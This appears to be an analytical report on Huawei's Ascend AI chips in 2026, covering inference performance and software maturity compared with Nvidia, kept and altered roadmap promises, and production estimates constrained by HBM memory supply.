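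By December, DeepSeek was serving V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on the 950 at scale. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released the code it uses to do so. In the two hours of data that Faisal describes, requests averaged 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds. Processing that many tokens from scratch in that time would require a speed of about 350,000 tokens a second for a single request. Most of each prompt was therefore probably already stored from an earlier exchange, so the short wait is weak evidence of the chip's prefill speed.

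An outside estimate puts the practical gap between Nvidia's B300 and an Ascend at three to five times. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares a test of 72 B300s in one rack with a modelled cluster of 16,000 Ascends. The rack produced 79 billion tokens a day, while the cluster could handle 6.9 trillion in theory and 3.1 to 4.8 trillion after downtime and uneven demand. Per chip, the B300's lead is 2.5 times with the theoretical figure and 3.7 to 5.7 times with the realistic one. The realistic figure allows for downtime only on Huawei's side, and the test gave Nvidia shorter prompts and specially tuned software. The estimate is too rough to settle the matter, but the practical gap is plausibly smaller than the 6.75-fold gap in peak FP4 speed, because the B300 has only twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth.

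### CANN against CUDA

Every operation in a model needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on the chip. If nobody has written a fast kernel for an operation in a new model, the software uses generic code, which can be much slower. On the day DeepSeek V4 came out, for example, AMD's MI355X could produce only one or two tokens a second per user. Within a month AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times as fast, almost entirely by replacing generic code with fast kernels.

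Nvidia's customers rarely face this problem, because CUDA has many more developers and most new models appear on it first. Even on Nvidia's chips, throughput depends on the serving software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another.

Huawei released CANN in 2018 and began to open its source code in August 2025. Huawei has also made the Ascend 950 easier to program. Nvidia code was hard to adapt to earlier Ascends because they relied on instructions that each process a whole row of numbers. The 950 can also run many small threads at once, as CUDA programs do.

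General-purpose tools still lag behind Huawei's own. Triton is a language for writing kernels that can run on different companies' chips. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that Triton's matrix multiplication on Ascend is far slower than the version in Huawei's library, partly because Triton doesn't account for how the chip's memory works. The tests used the older 910B, so the 950 may do better.

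Analysts disagree about how mature CANN is. In September 2026, Epoch AI called it years behind CUDA. A month later, Shan and Patel described Huawei's software as "already mature and well developed" and predicted that DeepSeek would mainly use it by 2028 or even 2027. The two views are easier to reconcile if CANN works well for DeepSeek's models, which many engineers have spent months on, and less well for everything else.

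### Whether Chinese labs will improve CANN

Epoch AI argues that Nvidia owes much of its software lead to its customers. Leading labs push the chips to their limits and find bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes and takes into account when designing its next chip. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. They are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to get more out of each Ascend, and they tend to publish their code.

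On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its software tools, including its kernels for attention and for communication between experts. Huawei says in a release carried by 财经网 that outside developers now make up 61% of CANN's contributors, a majority for the first time, and that more than 5,200 developers are active each month. Developers can also install Ascend support from the website of PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models.

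DeepSeek's kernels suit DeepSeek's designs, so a lab with a different kind of model would have to write some of its own. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI, so some of their best engineering work goes into CUDA. CUDA also keeps improving, as the B200's gain in six weeks shows. CANN will probably get much better at running popular Chinese models long before it becomes a general replacement for CUDA.

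### Training

Training demands more of software than serving does. The chips also have to calculate how to adjust every weight, and they must finish each step together. A fault in one chip can stop the whole run, and small numerical errors can build up over weeks.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

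A more limited attempt succeeded in June 2026. According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all of the model's weights, which is harder than adjusting a small part of them, but it was refining a model that already worked rather than training one from scratch. Its cluster was also small compared with the 100,000 chips that Huawei says are now needed to train the largest models. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chipmakers have done well in inference but still struggle with training.

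Huawei says developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend. Some may be large, since Huawei's own Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters, but the total does not show how long the training runs took or how often they failed.

A better test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to make the Ascend 950 the main training hardware for its next model, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). If DeepSeek completes that run without falling back on Nvidia, it will have done something it could not do with R2. The most useful figures to publish would be the share of peak speed the run achieved and the time it lost to faults.

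## Huawei's record of delivering Ascend chips on time and in volume

Every comparison for 2027 and 2028 assumes that Huawei will deliver what it has announced. It has met its dates for the Ascend 950 series so far, but the products it lists are slower than it promised, and its largest known 950 system has an eighth as many chips as planned. In 2025 Huawei probably made about four times as many Ascends as a US official had predicted. It used foreign memory and many foreign processor dies to make them, and it can no longer legally buy either.

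| Chip | First available | Maker of the processor dies | Estimated volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | August 2019 | TSMC | no good estimate |
| 910B | about 2023 | SMIC, probably TSMC too | 300,000 from late 2024 to the end of 2025 |
| 910C | by March 2025 | SMIC and TSMC | 610,000 over the same period |
| 950PR | March 2026 | SMIC | 750,000 planned for 2026 |
| 950DT | September 2026 | SMIC | 320,000 in 2026 |

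The 950PR's volume is Huawei's reported plan, and the others are estimates from Epoch AI.

### The 910 and 910B

In October 2018, Huawei said the Ascend 910 would be available in the second quarter of 2019, with 256 TFLOPS at FP16 and a power draw of 350 W. It launched the chip in August 2019, up to a quarter late, at the promised speed and with a lower power rating of 310 W. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence of what Huawei can do now, because TSMC made the 910's processor dies and US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

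Huawei published no schedule for the 910B or 910C. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report from September 2025, describes that month's roadmap as a break with the company's habit of keeping its plans secret. The record of the 910B and 910C is therefore evidence of how many chips Huawei can make, but not of whether it delivers on time. The evidence on timing comes from one chip from 2019 and two from 2026.

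### The 910C's imported parts

Huawei launched its 384-chip system, built from 910Cs, in March 2025. Gulf News reports that the company then struggled to supply the chips for much of the year, though output improved over the summer. Joining two processor dies in one package was difficult, and too many of the dies produced were faulty. Rivals such as Cambricon won some of the customers Huawei couldn't supply.

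A teardown cited by Epoch AI found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside the 910C. Teardowns cover only a few units, so this one can't tell us what share of all 910Cs had TSMC dies. But we can work out roughly how far TSMC's supply would have gone. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which it calls a shell company. (Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.) If a wafer cost $10,000, which is an assumption, Huawei got

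$500 million ÷ $10,000 = 50,000 wafers.

About 80 whole dies of the 910C's size fit on a round wafer, so that makes about 4 million dies before testing.

The 910B needs one processor die and the 910C needs two. The volumes in the table therefore come to

300,000 + 2 × 610,000 = 1.52 million dies,

or 1.9 million if a fifth of the packages fail in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes. TSMC's wafers could have supplied all of them if about 48% of the dies worked. TSMC had been making 7 nm chips for years by then, so its yield was probably at least that high.

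Huawei also used dies made by SMIC. Bloomberg's sources call SMIC Huawei's main partner and say the 910 line uses an enhanced version of SMIC's 7 nm process. But Huawei could have reached its 2025 volume without SMIC making a large share of the dies.

The memory is easier to trace. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies built up a stock of about 13 million HBM stacks, each holding 16 GB, before US controls on HBM took effect. It assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which is 10.4 million stacks. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight, so with the same assembly losses Huawei would have used

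(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000, because it thinks smuggled HBM went into some of the 2025 chips and left more of the stockpile unused. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

The 910C's volume is a weak guide to later output because Huawei can't repeat its purchase from TSMC, and Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. The remaining 16 GB stacks are also too small and too slow for the new chips. The 950DT has room for four stacks, so its 96 GB version needs 24 GB in each.

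Some of what Huawei learned from the 910C carries over to the 950. Huawei and its partners packaged hundreds of thousands of two-die chips, connected them in large systems and got demanding customers to use them. The 950 requires all of those skills, but it also depends on SMIC's yields and on memory from Chinese factories, which the 910C hardly tested.

### How many Ascends Huawei made in 2025

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Later figures are much higher. The last column converts each figure into H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.8 of an H100 and a 910B as about 0.34.

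| Source | Date | Figure for 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | at most 200,000 chips | at most 160,000 |
| Gulf News | September 2025 | about 300,000 910Cs, and up to 1 million dies for all Ascends | up to about 380,000 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 chips | about 520,000 |

The second and third rows differ less than they appear to. The 300,000 910Cs in Bloomberg's figure would use 600,000 dies. The other 400,000 dies could go into 400,000 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 chips.

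The two estimates differ more in the mix of chips than in the total. Epoch AI estimates that two thirds of the chips are 910Cs, so 800,000 chips would need about 1.3 million dies, a third more than Bloomberg's upper limit. Bloomberg's figure came from people describing Huawei's plans with more than three months of the year left, and it included dies already in stock. Epoch AI had another year of evidence, but its figure is an outside estimate. A total of 700,000 to 800,000 chips seems reasonable, but the number of 910Cs is less certain.

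Kessler's figure was almost certainly too low. He may have counted only the dies SMIC could make and left out the TSMC dies Huawei had in storage. He also spoke before output improved over the summer. Or he may have meant only the 910C, since Huawei told customers in 2025 that it could sell them 200,000 of those by the end of the year. It was reserving about 100,000 more for its cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects.

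Even at 800,000 chips, Huawei was far behind Nvidia, which by Epoch AI's count sold 4.5 million in 2025.

### SuperPoDs in use

Huawei's own figures for its 384-chip system give a partial check on these estimates. In September 2025, Xu said that the company had deployed more than 300 of them to over 20 customers. If all were full size, they held

300 × 384 ≈ 115,000 chips.

That is more than half of Kessler's limit for the whole year, in about six months and in a single product.

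In March 2026, Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* put the number of systems in the "hundreds". By September, Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne. A thousand full-size systems would hold 384,000 chips.

The thousand systems are 910C systems, as TechNode reported on the day of the announcement. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), published a day later, gave the figure without naming the chip and mentioned the 950 in the same sentence, so a reader could easily mistake the thousand for 950 systems. Huawei said its 950 systems had "entered commercial use" but did not say how many.

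The total of 384,000 chips may be too high. The first 20 or so customers had about 15 systems each, while the roughly 350 who came later took about two each. Many of the later customers may be smaller companies or public bodies that bought fewer than the full 384 chips per system. Wang, who announced the new total, gave no breakdown.

Huawei said in September 2026 that it would not expand fully into foreign markets because demand for its AI chips exceeded supply. Few chips are therefore likely to go unsold, so its shipments show roughly how many it can make. TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that Huawei was nonetheless preparing to launch the 950 series in South Korea in the fourth quarter of 2026.

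### The 950PR: on time, in a slower grade

Xu promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026. Huawei put the Atlas 350, a card with one 950PR, on sale on 20 March, 11 days before the quarter ended.

It's less clear when Huawei began making the chip in volume. Epoch AI says the first quarter, while ETNews says April. If ETNews is right, the first cards came from a small early batch. Either way, 950s were still scarce when DeepSeek released V4 in late April.

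The card is also slower than the chip Xu described. *Huawei Connect 2025*, a summary of the plan by the research firm Forrester, lists the 950PR's announced specifications, and TrendForce gives the memory figures for the chip and card that Huawei launched.

| | Announced in 2025 | Atlas 350 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1 PFLOPS | 804 TFLOPS | 20% |
| FP4 | 2 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS | 22% |
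| Memory | 128 GB | 112 GB | 12.5% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s | 12.5% |

The faster grade of the 950PR has the full memory but reaches only 919 TFLOPS at FP8, so neither grade delivers the promised petaflop.

The 950PR is better evidence that Huawei can carry out its later plans than the much larger output of 910Cs, because it is probably the first Ascend that Huawei can make in large numbers without dies from TSMC or memory from South Korea. Its dies come from SMIC and its memory probably comes from CXMT.

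### The 950DT: slightly early, with less memory

The 950DT has shipped. Xu promised it for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the first systems were running shortly before that.

In June, a Huawei vice president said the company would install 950DTs in its own cloud in August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Huawei later scheduled its 950 cloud service to open commercially on 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries. The later dates don't necessarily mean a delay, since a cloud company has to install and test chips before renting them out.

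Systems outside Huawei's own cloud provide better evidence. ServerNews reports that Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch started up a liquid-cooled cluster in September, with room for 1,024 950DTs. Another cluster started running in the southern port of Shantou in mid-November. It is next to an undersea cable landing station and serves foreign customers, who send it data and receive the AI's answers. Huawei can therefore earn money abroad without exporting scarce chips.

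Like the 950PR, the 950DT falls short of its announced specification as delivered. Huawei's two listed 950DT systems use slower grades with 96 GB of memory per chip, a third less than announced. During decode, the smaller capacity limits how many users' contexts fit on the chip, but it doesn't slow each read, because memory bandwidth is still the full 4 TB/s.

The cloud service's published figures fit both the fastest grade and the 32-core grade, so they don't show which one it uses. TechNode reports up to 1 EFLOPS at FP8 and 2 EFLOPS at FP4 for 1,024 chips. The fastest grade would provide 1.06 and 2.06 EFLOPS, and the 32-core grade would provide 0.94 and 1.83. Both pairs round to the published numbers.

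The same article lists 256 TB of memory for the system, but its 1,024 chips have only 98 TB of HBM in the 96 GB version and 147 TB in the 144 GB version. The rest must be slower memory, probably attached to the system's ordinary processors, so the 256 TB isn't comparable with Xu's figures for HBM.

In 2025, Bloomberg's sources described the 950DT as a "radical" design with four dies and said Huawei wanted to make 100,000 of them. The finished chip has two processor dies and two smaller ones for input and output, which matches that description if the sources counted both kinds. Huawei hasn't said how many it has delivered. The largest known order, from DeepSeek, is still pending. DeepSeek was still building the data centre for its 950DTs in September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

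The 960DT could arrive with similar shortfalls. If its first systems miss the announced FP8 speed by the same proportion as the two 950DT systems, each chip would reach 1.6 to 1.8 PFLOPS instead of 2. Rubin would then be 9.5 to 11 times as fast, compared with 8.75 times on the announced figures. A one-third cut in memory would leave the 960DT with 192 GB instead of 288 GB. Forecasts should also allow for shortfalls from Nvidia, which cut Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13% before settling the final specification.

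### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

Huawei has introduced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD several times, so it is easy to mistake an announcement for a delivery. After Xu's keynote, Huawei (2026) announced the system's "global debut" in Barcelona on 2 March. In *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, Li (2026) called the July showing of the 1,024-chip version the system's first public display.

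Some coverage repeated the old performance claims after the system shrank. The headline of Jin (2026), *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, describes the 1,024-chip machine as several times as fast as Nvidia's Rubin rack, which was true only of the planned 8,192-chip version.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that an 8,192-chip system is in operation. The Shanghai cluster has room for one 1,024-chip SuperPoD at most. Shantou's size is unknown, but its budget of $150 million gives a rough upper limit. At $20,000 per 950DT, Epoch AI's assumed price, the whole budget would buy

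$150 million ÷ $20,000 = 7,500 chips,

with nothing left for networking, cooling or the building. If the chip costs $32,000 after this year's price increase, the limit falls to about 4,700. Huawei is a partner in the project and may have charged less, so this doesn't strictly rule out a full-size system, but it makes one unlikely.

DeepSeek's data centre is a more plausible place for the full-size version, since its 160,000 chips would fill almost 20 of them. But the same chips could instead fill 156 of the smaller ones, and reports don't say how DeepSeek will connect them. Huawei has until 31 December to meet Xu's date, but its product page no longer lists the full-size version.

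### Promises kept, altered and pending

The table compares the plan Xu presented in September 2025 with the position in early December 2026.

| Product | Promised in 2025 | Position in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026; 1 PFLOPS at FP8, 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | On sale since 20 March 2026; card has 804 TFLOPS, 112 GB, 1.4 TB/s | Date kept, specification altered |
| 950DT | Q4 2026; 1 PFLOPS at FP8, 144 GB, 4 TB/s | Running since September 2026; listed systems have 804–919 TFLOPS, 96 GB, 4 TB/s per chip | Date kept, specification altered |
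| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Q4 2026; up to 8,192 chips | 1,024-chip version in commercial use; no known 8,192-chip system | Date kept, size altered |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Q4 2026; more than 520,000 chips | Huawei was deploying and testing a 256,000-chip cluster in September | Size altered, completion pending |
| 960 | Q4 2027; 2 PFLOPS at FP8, 4 at FP4 | 960DT due in Q1 2027 and 960PR in Q3 2027; FP4 goal for the 960PR raised to 8 PFLOPS | Pending, date moved earlier |
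| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Q4 2027; up to 15,488 chips | Atlas 960E due in Q3 or Q4 2027, with up to 4,096 chips | Pending, size altered |
| 970 | Q4 2028; 4 PFLOPS at FP8, 8 at FP4 | Due in 2028; goals reportedly now 3.6 PFLOPS at FP8 and 14 at FP4 | Pending, goals reportedly altered |

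## How many chips each company can make, and the total compute

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so its lead in compute is larger. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. More than 40% of that compute depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

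### The 2026 total by source of memory

Each Ascend model needs a particular kind of memory, so Epoch AI estimates how much of each kind Huawei can get and calculates the number of chips from that. The last two columns give the results of the H100-equivalent formula for each row, and they add up to the published total.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents |
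|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | What remains of the foreign HBM stockpile | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

The 910C is the oldest chip in the table, but it provides 39% of the compute. Once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects this year, Huawei would need about 670,000 more 950DTs to replace that compute. That is 2.8 times as many as Chinese HBM supports in 2026.

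Half of the chips are 950PRs, and the number of 950PRs is what Huawei planned in March, when RTHK (2026) reported that full shipments would start only in the second half of the year. If Huawei makes only 500,000 of them, its total falls to about 754,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's total.

The 4% and 1% figures count different things. The 1% leaves out smuggled and stockpiled HBM, as one would expect, but it also leaves out the 950PR, which Huawei can probably make without any imported memory. For 2026, the possible baselines are:

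| What counts | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Chinese HBM and non-HBM memory | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Chinese HBM alone | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.5% |

Epoch AI uses the top and bottom rows. The middle row is a better measure of what Huawei could make in 2026 without foreign memory. In the bottom row, the share starts at about half a percent and reaches 1% in 2028, so "around 1% through 2028" is a rounded figure.

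### From wafers to chips

The Chinese-HBM baseline starts with the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. Epoch AI takes its year-end figures from SemiAnalysis: 5,000 wafers a month in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes XMC makes a tenth as much.

These are year-end rates, and a wafer started today takes about five months to end up in a finished Ascend. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was making far fewer than 30,000 a month. Epoch AI says these two adjustments cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be:

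30,000 × 12 ÷ 4 = 90,000 wafers.

Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's:

90,000 × 0.75 + 9,000 = 76,500 wafers.

The next step is yield. The model's 240,000 chips have 96 GB each, or 23 million GB in all, so each wafer provides

23 million GB ÷ 76,500 ≈ 300 GB

that reaches a working Ascend. Epoch AI thinks the 96 GB chips have four stacks of eight memory dies, which makes 3 GB per die and 100 useful dies per wafer. If a die measures 130 mm², which is an assumption, a wafer holds nearly 500. About four fifths would then be lost to faulty dies, failed stacks and failed packages. That is a very low yield, but CXMT is new to HBM, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack.

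The same steps give a rough projection to 2028. The table assumes that wafer starts rise steadily between the year-end figures. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, because Epoch AI expects other Chinese chip designers to take more. The 2028 chip count follows from its bandwidth estimate. The memory per wafer for 2027 is about halfway between the values for the other two years.

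| Chips finished in | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers | 90,000 | 385,000 | 726,000 |
| Huawei's wafers, with XMC's | 76,500 | 308,000 | 544,000 |
| Usable memory per wafer | 300 GB | 400 GB | 520 GB |
| Huawei's usable HBM | 23 million GB | 123 million GB | 281 million GB |
| Chips | 240,000 950DTs | 430,000 960DTs or 1.3 million 950DTs | 980,000 960s |
| H100-equivalents | 0.12 million | 0.4–0.65 million | just under 1 million |

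Huawei's compute grows eightfold in two years only if CXMT adds wafers on schedule and gets about 70% more usable memory from each one. Without the extra memory per wafer, Huawei's 2028 output would be closer to 0.6 million H100-equivalents.

All this assumes that HBM, not logic or packaging, limits Huawei. The assumption looks safe for logic. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC's advanced lines to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If we use the earlier illustrative yields (62 good dies per wafer for the 950 and 19 for the 910C) and assume a fifth of packages fail, 1.5 million Ascends would take about 8,300 wafers a month, or 14% of that capacity. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

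Packaging is harder to check. If it turns out to be the tighter limit, Epoch AI's estimates become upper bounds.

### Where the 200-fold gap comes from

On Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's lead in total compute is nearly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. Epoch AI divides it into the memory each company can use and the compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
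| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total compute** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

The usable-HBM row reflects both the number of wafers and how well each company's suppliers turn them into working memory. In 2026, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at 288 GB each, hold 1.7 billion GB. That is 74 times Huawei's 23 million GB, which matches the published ratio almost exactly.

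Memory supply explains most of the gap in 2026. By 2028, memory supply and chip performance contribute about equally, because Nvidia will have moved on to faster chips while CXMT and XMC will have expanded. More HBM would still raise Huawei's output in proportion, but even with as much usable HBM as Nvidia, Huawei would have only a ninth as much compute.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, with 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The 96 GB 950DT has slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's average chip this year, but that advantage won't last, because Nvidia's newer memory is much faster per stack. Epoch AI made these estimates when Nvidia still advertised 22 TB/s for Rubin, so the final figure of 19.2 TB/s should narrow the bandwidth gap a little without affecting the compute gap.

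### Why an earlier 960 adds little compute

Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte grows about 3.4-fold between 2026 and 2028, partly because of Huawei's designs. In the 2025 plan, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the 960 has twice the compute and twice the memory of the 950DT, so its compute per gigabyte is the same. Compared with the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Huawei lists in its systems, the 960 has a third less compute per gigabyte.

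Suppose that Huawei has 28.8 million GB of HBM. It could build any one of these:

| Chip | Memory each | Chips | H100-equivalents | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 96 GB | 300,000 | 152,000 | 1.20 million TB/s |
| 950DT | 144 GB | 200,000 | 101,000 | 0.80 million TB/s |
| 960DT | 288 GB | 100,000 | 101,000 | 0.96 million TB/s |
| 970, at the revised goal | 288 GB | 100,000 | 182,000 | 1.44 million TB/s |

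As long as HBM is scarce, moving from the 96 GB 950DT to the 960DT would lower Huawei's total compute by a third and its total bandwidth by a fifth. Bringing the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027 therefore gives Huawei a better top chip sooner but doesn't raise either total. On the day of the announcement, Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that capacity was still short.

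Huawei could avoid the loss by selling a 960DT with 192 GB, the same proportional cut it made to the 950DT. The same HBM would then go into 150,000 chips with 152,000 H100-equivalents. But there are good reasons to build the larger chip. A third as many packages means less assembly and networking, and a chip with more memory can hold more of a model. The 970 is the first planned Ascend with clearly more compute per gigabyte, but it arrives too late to matter much before 2029.

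### CXMT's ramp

The least certain input is how much HBM China is making. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet and that Huawei's own HBM had no named source. By then, CXMT should already have started all the HBM wafers needed for the estimated 240,000 950DTs.

Both could be right if "volume" means volume by Korean standards. The 240,000 chips need only 960,000 working stacks, less than a seventieth of the memory in Nvidia's chips for the year. Huawei is clearly getting suitable memory, because clusters of 950DTs have been running since September. But no public count confirms the 240,000 figure. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Huawei's total from all sources would fall from 880,000 to about 759,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's total.

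Price increases suggest that HBM does limit production. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the 950DT's indicated price to above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20% to 50% in two months. Its rival Cambricon also raised prices. Huawei's new price is nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed.

The ramp matters much more for 2028, when nearly all of Huawei's compute in this baseline depends on it. According to SemiAnalysis figures, CXMT will devote 8.6% of its wafer capacity to HBM in 2026, 13.1% in 2027 and 20% in 2028. It could devote more, since it already makes the underlying memory. But Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that it hadn't yet installed the equipment to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, and after a record year for ordinary memory it has less reason to convert them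 quickly. If CXMT doubled its HBM output in 2028, Huawei's compute would rise to about 2% of Nvidia's.

CXMT also has to make better HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could begin in 2027. (Risk production is an early run before a process is fully proven.) The 960DT probably needs memory about as fast as HBM3E, but chips finished in the first quarter of 2027 need wafers from autumn 2026. Early supplies of the 960DT could therefore be very small.

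Huawei's own HBM design may be a partial answer. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that it has twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current chips. More pins would raise the bandwidth of each stack, but they wouldn't increase the gigabytes each wafer yields.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI bases its speculative smuggling estimate on the monthly revenue of two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, that have allegedly moved Samsung's HBM into China. It treats anything above their normal revenue as smuggling, converts it at $15 per GB and gives Huawei 80% of the result. Working backwards from the 80,000 chips it attributes to smuggling in 2026, and assuming that a fifth of packages fail:

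80,000 × 96 GB ÷ 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 12 million GB, or $180 million.

Ordinary sales could easily account for some of that. A higher price per gigabyte would also mean fewer chips. At $30, the same revenue would correspond to 40,000. Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that this route had closed, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal, but they didn't rule out other routes.

Without smuggled HBM, Huawei would make 150,000 fewer 910Cs and 80,000 fewer 950DTs this year, and its total would fall to about 721,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1% of Nvidia's. This scenario removes the HBM smuggled in 2026 and also the HBM smuggled in 2025, which let Huawei save part of the stockpile.

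Epoch AI considers a deliberately implausible case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB and would raise Huawei's output to 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's.

### Chips without HBM

Huawei can avoid the HBM shortage by building more chips like the 950PR, which uses slower memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. Epoch AI sees no sign of this in the memory specifications of later Ascends. The published figures for the 960PR suggest otherwise:

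950PR: 1,600 GB/s ÷ 128 GB = 12.5 GB/s per GB

960PR: 2,400 GB/s ÷ 192 GB = 12.5 GB/s per GB.

The 960DT has 33 GB/s of memory bandwidth per GB of capacity. The 960PR has exactly the same ratio as its predecessor, so Huawei probably plans to use the same kind of memory.

If so, the Chinese-HBM baseline is too low for 2028. A million 960PRs, at 2 PFLOPS each in FP8, would add about a million H100-equivalents. That would double Huawei's output to roughly 2% of Nvidia's. The chips would need 192 million GB of memory, twice as much as the 950PRs planned for this year need. Even if each chip had twice the 950PR's logic silicon, SMIC could make the dies with about 7,000 wafers a month.

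960PRs would mostly be useful for prefill, so Huawei would still want 950DTs or 960DTs to go with them. Measuring a large stock of 960PRs in H100-equivalents would overstate how useful they are to a customer serving long answers.

### Nvidia's side of the estimate

Nvidia's total depends on how many of its chips are Rubins, since a Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s and a B300 as about 2.5. For 5.9 million chips to provide 23 million H100-equivalents, about 1.3 million of them must be Rubins.

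That may be too many Rubins. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip, with its share of the rack, sold for $50,000, Nvidia had sold about 400,000 by then. To reach the full-year figure, it would need to add more than twice that number in under ten weeks, although chips leave the factory some time before Nvidia books the sale. With 800,000 Rubins for the year, Nvidia's total would be 20 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share would be 4.4%.

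The main uncertainty for 2028 is how much memory Rubin Ultra will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, and 38 PFLOPS at FP4. It expects Nvidia to get 44% of the world's HBM that year, down from 52% in 2026. If the HBM supply is fixed, Nvidia can make more chips by putting less memory in each, so the reported memory cut would increase its total compute. The table uses a constant 11-to-1 Nvidia lead in usable HBM and treats all Nvidia's chips as one type.

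| Nvidia's chip in 2028 | FP8 | Lead in compute per GB | Lead in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra, 192 GB | 19 PFLOPS | 14× | 157× |
| Rubin Ultra, 256 GB | 19 PFLOPS | 11× | 118× |
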